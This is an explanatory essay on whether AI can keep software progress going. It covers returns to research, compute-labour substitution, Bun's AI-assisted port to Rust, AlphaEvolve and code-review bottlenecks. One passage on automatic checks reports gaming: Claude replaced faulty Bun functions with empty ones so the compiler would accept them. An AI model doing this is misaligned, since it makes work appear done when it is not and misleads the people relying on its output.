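The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues (2020), which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, the productivity of the US economy, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and equipment, grew by 1.41 per cent a year. Research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, or nearly thirtyfold over the period. Growth did not speed up in proportion, so each researcher contributed much less to it than before. Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. Each doubling of productivity then takes more than eight times as much cumulative research as the last.

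Erdil and colleagues found this evidence weaker than it looks. Productivity and research effort rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference to progress. Part of the problem may be the measure of research. Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education, and critics have argued that other reasonable measures give different results.

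An economy-wide figure is also a poor guide to software, where a single discovery can make a program thousands of times faster. Erdil and colleagues therefore made separate estimates for five kinds of software:

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | Test games run per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.4 |
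| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Learning by trial and reward | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

Tadepalli calculated the 95 per cent interval for chess from the published standard error. The other intervals cover 90 per cent.

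The last column divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, which gives r correctly only if both have been growing steadily for long enough. For chess, this ratio is nearly three times too high. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, but a model fitted to 255 measurements gives an r of only 0.83. At that value, 23 per cent growth in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency, so Stockfish's progress would probably slow even if testing kept expanding at the same rate. If testing stopped expanding, the fitted β of 0.476 implies that efficiency growth would fall from 55 to 15 per cent a year over ten years, during which the program would become about 15 times as efficient.

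Chess has the best data of the five fields, but the data measure effort by the number of tests that computers ran, not by the number or ability of the designers. More testing may speed up improvement, but quick improvement may also lead people to contribute more computers to a project.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress over the whole period. They started with a range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used that measurement to narrow it. They warn that the results depend on the starting assumptions and on which papers count as belonging to the field. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough because they assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, in step with Moore's law. They based this assumption on the "time leap" experiment, which found that software had helped at least as much as hardware.

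A high r does not necessarily mean rapid progress. Computer vision programs doubled in efficiency every nine months, much faster than SAT solvers did. But the simple ratios imply that the number of authors grew by nearly 90 per cent a year in computer vision, compared with about 9 per cent for SAT solvers. If both fields stopped recruiting, the growth in effort that supported their progress would fall far more in computer vision.

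### Newer estimates for AI

Tadepalli lists several later estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) obtained 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden (2025) obtained 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Whether r exceeds 1 matters mainly when software itself contributes to research. With a fixed group of human designers, progress slows whenever β is positive, even if r is above 1.

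Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure combines four estimates, one of which is how quickly the computation needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. But the same shortcut gave too high a value for Stockfish, and the underlying estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

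Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as companies train larger models, so part of the efficiency gain may not come from current research.

A headcount also leaves out computers. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth rates of all research inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They cite estimates that about a third of the cost of developing a model goes to researchers and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the other two thirds goes to chips, research effort grows about 2.9-fold a year, which would lower Tadepalli's estimate of r from 1.07 to about 0.85. This calculation is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending or how many of their employees do research.

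These estimates help to show how quickly progress would slow, but none of them could have detected a ceiling, because the equation behind them assumes that progress never stops.

### Do designers or computers set the pace?

Robin Hanson raised a more basic doubt on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The similar rates of progress in algorithms and hardware puzzled him because the two industries are so different. Huge companies develop hardware through closely coordinated research, while many small groups of specialists develop algorithms and copy one another. He considered four explanations:

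- Hardware and algorithms are both digital, so designers can use formal reasoning to improve them. Hanson doubted this because many other digital technologies improve more slowly.
- Better software tools speed up both kinds of research. But people in the two fields do not usually give such tools much of the credit.
- New algorithms make each new generation of hardware possible. Hanson had not heard this from the people involved.
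- There are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and faster computers let people explore more of them.

Hanson found the last explanation the most plausible. If it is right, designers have no shortage of ideas, and progress in software depends mainly on how many ideas they can test. A fixed number of designers would then matter less than a halt in hardware progress. Brundage notes that faster hardware speeds up research by allowing a larger number and wider range of experiments in a given time.

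Hanson later added that designers might already know better algorithms that are impractical on small computers. Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem with n items, and another takes 1,000n. The second is slower for fewer than 1,000 items, but 1,000 times as fast for a million. As computers become able to handle larger problems, people switch to the second method without anyone inventing anything.

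In the SAT experiment, solvers from 2019 performed well on computers from around 1999, so they did not need modern hardware to run. Their designers may still have needed modern hardware to find and test them.

Hanson also predicted that if hardware sets the pace, algorithms that work in parallel should keep improving while step-by-step algorithms slow down. This is because processors were no longer getting much faster at doing one step after another, but computers could do more and more steps at once. Linear programming fits the prediction well, since the older step-by-step methods have improved far more slowly than the newer ones for graphics processors. But the history of textbook algorithms does not fit it, because improvements to parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, long before most computers had several processors.

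The two rates may also match less closely than they seem to, because the evidence came mostly from fields that people had chosen to measure. In their broader census, Sherry and Thompson observed that hardware improved smoothly, while algorithms improved in large but infrequent steps. In an earlier draft of the census, the average algorithm family had improved only 1.4 times since its first algorithm. A decade without progress on a given problem is therefore normal, regardless of what happens to designers or hardware.

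### Can more computing make up for a fixed number of designers?

If research needs both people and computers, R depends on two inputs. Let L be the labour of designers and K the computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine them with a standard formula from economics:

R = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

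γ is the weight given to computing. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1, but not when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

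Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, research effort starts at 1, and the number of designers never changes. The table shows how much extra computing raises R.

| σ | R with 100 times the computing | R with 10,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, effort can at most double, so progress slows much as it does when effort is constant. With σ at 1 or above, a fixed group of designers can sustain steady growth in efficiency as long as its computing power keeps growing exponentially.

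Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ per cent. Over the period, wages rose, computing became much cheaper, and the companies used far more computing per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, so computing and labour appear to be strong substitutes.

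Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of computing. Experiments on models near the size of the latest ones need more computing as models grow, so they counted how many such experiments a company could afford. Although chips became cheaper, models grew so quickly that the cost of each large experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so large experiments and labour appear to be useful only together.

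The two estimates come from the same 27 observations but conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers need from their computers. Total computing power is the better measure if experiments on small models show which ideas will work on large ones, while the number of large experiments is better if researchers can learn only from large models. Whitfill and Wu, citing Tom Davidson's summary of the debate, note that researchers can save computing power by choosing and designing their experiments well, while sceptics reply that ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of it.

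The two largest advances in language models support different sides. Low-compute experiments on small models could have revealed the Transformer's advantage, but they could easily have missed the mistake that the Chinchilla rule corrected.

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The fixed ratio keeps the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, though the two figures may use different definitions.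 An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

Whitfill and Wu's headcounts include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. The estimate of 2.58 is also less stable than the other, falling to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculate the price of computing differently. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all of these tests. Companies may also have bought more computers for reasons largely unrelated to wages, such as new money from investors.

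Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive and ask AI companies to publish what they spend on experiments each year. Tadepalli needed a similar number for how well different research tasks can replace one another, and took 0.61 from an earlier Epoch AI model of automation. Such models rely partly on estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the wider economy, so the figure may not apply to software research. If it did describe how well computing can replace designers, and the two had equal weight, unlimited computing could raise the research effort of a fixed staff at most about threefold.

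## Do AI systems that write software remove the limit?

If only people can design software, extra computing power may do little to help a fixed number of designers. Language models now write software, so they could add designers whose number and ability can grow. Programmers have used them widely since 2022 for autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a person types. Since early 2025, programmers have also used coding agents, which take a task in plain English, edit the files, run the program and correct mistakes. Producing more code does not necessarily mean producing better ideas, so the wider scope of these tasks is little evidence of more sophisticated design.

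### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. His team kept fixing bugs that the Rust compiler would have rejected, such as using a block of memory after releasing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's AI system Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product.

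Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and saved the answers as a guide. He then tried the translation process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days. Nothing worked at that point, so Sumner used similar loops to clear about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year, so that is $55,000 per engineer-year saved.

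The port depended on existing tests, which contain over a million individual checks. Bun's developers had written them in a different language from Bun itself, so the same tests could check both versions. Sumner accepted the new code only after every test passed on all six types of machine. As Dijkstra warned, passing tests did not prove that no bugs remained. Users and developers have since found 19 new faults, all now fixed. In one, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check. Zig always ran that step, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the step was removed too.

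Most of this account is self-reported, including the estimate of a year's work. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

A port adds little scope, since the new program does what the old one did. On the same hardware, the new version is 2 to 5 per cent faster, and after 2,000 runs of one demanding job it was using 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old one. But people had devised the ideas behind these gains, including Rust's ownership types, years earlier. The port is more important as evidence about lock-in. Lanier argued that people keep old software because replacing it is too painful, and Sumner writes that the realistic alternative to the port was to go on fixing the same bugs forever.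 If AI can replace a large program in two weeks, one cause of an institutional stall becomes weaker, at least for programs with equally thorough tests.

### More code, fewer extra releases

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a colleague usually reviews before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

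Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and his colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 50 per cent and the comparison group's rises by 20 per cent, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or a 25 per cent increase. The effect was about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and grew with further use. By April 2026, the main estimate was a 46 per cent increase over output without AI. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time, but they also describe the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending.

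The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories the company had started since 2022. In older ones it was 12 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference is consistent with Lehman's laws, under which programs become harder to change as they age, but the newer code also used more modern technology.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further, to the finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, together with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This kept secret AI users out of the comparison group, but it also means that other changes between the two years could affect the results. For developers who used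 autocomplete and both kinds of agent, the increases were:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved groups of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on three of them and changed little on the fourth, SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not increased on any of the four. If scope includes users as well as lines of code, AI has so far expanded it much less than the amount of code suggests. Private business software, which these figures mostly exclude, may have grown differently.

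A broader estimate is lower still. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6 per cent.

None of these studies measures sophistication, since pull requests and releases, like lines of code, are units of scope.

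### How AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a system built at Google DeepMind, is more informative about sophistication because its purpose is to find better algorithms. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call it an evolutionary coding agent. A person gives it a description of the problem, a starting program, which is usually simple and slow, and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any proposed program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve cannot alter the evaluator. It then repeats four steps:

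1. It picks some of the better programs it has stored.
2. It has language models suggest changes to them.
3. It runs each changed program through the evaluator.
4. It stores the correct programs with the highest scores.

The store must also contain varied programs, or the search would soon be limited to small variations on one of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes methods that balance high scores against variety in features such as program length.

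The loop is a form of Ashby's variation and selection, with language models supplying the variation. They do this far better than a table of random numbers could, because their changes often make sense, while random changes nearly always break a program. Unlike Samuel's program, which learned from its games, the models do not learn from the search, so all improvement accumulates in the store of programs.

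### One multiplication fewer

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying a pair of two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but requires more additions. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are two-by-two matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the standard 64.

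AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) soon gave a version that needs only ordinary fractions. A method with 47 multiplications already existed, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved on it for 14.

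Programmers can apply the four-by-four method repeatedly to larger matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs six levels, since 4⁶ = 4,096:

| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Standard | 4,096³ ≈ 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | 49⁶ ≈ 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48⁶ ≈ 12.2 billion |

AlphaEvolve's method saves about 12 per cent over Strassen's, before counting additions. Schardl's programmers had made a multiplication of this size 53,000 times as fast without reducing the amount of arithmetic, so AlphaEvolve's practical gain is small. It is still an increase in sophistication, and nobody had beaten 49 multiplications for ordinary arithmetic since 1969.

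Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, worked on a more theoretical version of the problem. For very large matrices with n rows and columns, the number of steps grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the lowest possible value of ω. The standard method gives 3 and Strassen's gives about 2.81. It cannot be below 2, because a program has to read all n² entries. Recent progress has been slow:

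| Year | Best proven upper limit on ω | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.371866 | |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |

All of these come from the laser method, a mathematical technique that has produced every improvement for 40 years. It turns the search for a better limit into an optimisation problem. Dupont and colleagues devised a new way to solve that problem, which let them adjust about 7 million numbers, compared with about 25,000 in earlier work. This improved the limit by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then refined their solver, which improved the limit by about another 0.000065, or 40 per cent of the total improvement.

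For matrices with a million rows, the 2026 improvement would reduce n^ω by about 0.2 per cent, and large constant factors already keep such algorithms out of use. The improvements are also shrinking, even though AI contributed to the latest one. The laser method may be nearly exhausted, but some other method could still bring a large advance.

### Results that a machine can check

Google DeepMind employees reported AlphaEvolve's results, but readers can verify them independently. Anyone can have a computer expand the 48 products and confirm that they combine into the 16 correct entries. A computer can also check the proof of the new limit on ω. Automatic checking matters even more during the search, because AlphaEvolve can try thousands of poor suggestions if rejecting each one takes very little computation.

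Many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but that a program can quickly check. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a free imitation of AlphaEvolve on one of them. The problem is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones so that no set of rows and columns of a given size meets only in ones. A program can quickly check any proposed grid. Where no such check exists, an expert has to certify the result, according to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*.

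Anthropic reports a faster rate of progress on a task with a simple score. An AI system receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run faster. Anthropic's models sped it up about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic's benchmark for a skilled person is a speedup of 4 times in four to eight hours.

The increase from 3 to 52 is more than four doublings in 11 months. But the company set the task, ran the test and published the result. The human figure covers at most a day's work, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month. The size of a speedup also depends on how slow the original code was, as the plain Python version of matrix multiplication showed. The result is good evidence that AI can do this sort of engineering quickly, but weaker evidence that it can find improvements that human designers could not.

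An automatic check helps only if it measures what people want. When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of Bun to compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepted although they did nothing. Sumner then changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies would reject such workarounds. Ashby's scheme had the same weakness. It matters most for qualities that nobody can score, such as how easy a program will be to change in ten years.

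### Human review

If AI systems write most of the code, people may become the limit at the point where they have to check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company increasingly relied on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
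| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the share that received a written comment fell to 21 per cent. The number with comments therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests each person could review carefully apparently stayed nearly fixed. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer than others of similar size to go from first human review to acceptance.

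Even so, the company doubled its output by replacing some human review with automated review. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and AI-written changes were not especially likely to need a quick repair. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check for this problem. Human review limits output only as long as a company requires it, and how much harm comes from giving it up is still unknown.

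Demirer and colleagues estimated how tight this limit is. Their model uses the same elasticity of substitution, σ, as Whitfill and Wu's. It treats the code from one stage and the human effort at the next as two inputs, and the estimated σ between them is 0.25. The inputs are therefore strong complements, so more code is of little use without more effort to review and assemble it. If AI supplied unlimited code at no cost, output at the next stage could grow at most by a factor of

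h^(σ/(σ − 1)) = h^(−1/3)

where h is the weight of human effort at that stage.

| Weight of human effort | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.26 times |
| 10% | 2.15 times |
| 1% | 4.64 times |
| 0.1% | 10 times |

By this formula, even a small human contribution can hold back the whole process if nothing can replace it. But the formula assumes that people put the same effort into each stage as before, which Demirer and colleagues admit is a significant simplification. Programmers who no longer write code can spend that time reviewing it, and one who used to split the day evenly between the two could review twice as much. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the researchers also expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks. Their estimate describes how people used the tools up to 2026, and could soon be out of date.

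AI reviewers may only partly relieve human reviewers, because similar reviewers tend to overlook the same things. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of all faults, one fault in a hundred gets past both when their oversights are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same faults. Reviews of scientific papers suggest that this is a real problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8 per cent were correct, so AI reviewers do find faults that people miss. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people. Three AI reviewers together made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made.

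A reviewer can often run software, unlike a scientific paper. But Bun's AI reviewers were all copies of Claude, as was the system that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

### Choosing problems and judging results

AlphaEvolve's users decide which problem is worth solving and how to score the answers, which can take several attempts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that many details of an experiment become clear only after the first results arrive. For example, someone might ask for the shortest delivery route, receive one that sends a lorry down a footpath, and only then realise that the score should have excluded footpaths. The system depends on the person for this correction because only the person knows what the route is for.

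Choosing what to work on may therefore become a limit as the work itself takes less effort. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. AlphaEvolve is designed for people to make that choice, so its results cannot show whether an AI system would choose badly. In app marketplaces, developers made more apps without attracting more use, and a growing share of new apps reached almost nobody, which suggests such a limit. However, Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether those apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

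Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished pieces of research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on work that answers their own question differently. Still, the result fits the pattern in the other evidence, since the agents succeeded at work a computer can check but failed at work that required an expert's judgement.

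AI systems are also imperfect judges of research. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports what authors and reviewers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, thought of AI-written reviews. About 54 per cent found them useful, but 49 per cent thought they had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

### Can the process sustain itself?

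If AI systems can improve the software that runs AI systems, each improvement might speed up the next. In the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, research effort R would then rise with the efficiency of software, A. Suppose that AI does all the research and that R is proportional to A. In suitable units, the growth rate of A becomes

θ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research, r, are above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. If β is 1 and growth starts at 40 per cent a year, a tenfold gain in software efficiency raises the growth rate to 63 per cent when r is 1.2 and lowers it to 25 per cent when r is 0.8. Tadepalli's interval for r in AI includes both values, so the data are consistent with either outcome.

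The calculation changes if people remain essential to some part of the research. If their number is fixed and the elasticity is below 1, AI can raise research effort only up to a limit, just as extra computing power can. Near that limit, progress slows as it does with constant effort. For progress to sustain itself, AI must therefore do nearly all the work people now do, including choosing problems and judging results, or substitute for human effort much better than the estimated elasticity of 0.25 implies.

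Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If the 26 per cent is a share of the original human effort, and AI removed all of that share, Brooks's formula gives a speedup of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. Supervision would reduce this speedup, while Claude's help with the other 74 per cent would increase it. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to remove half of the human effort.
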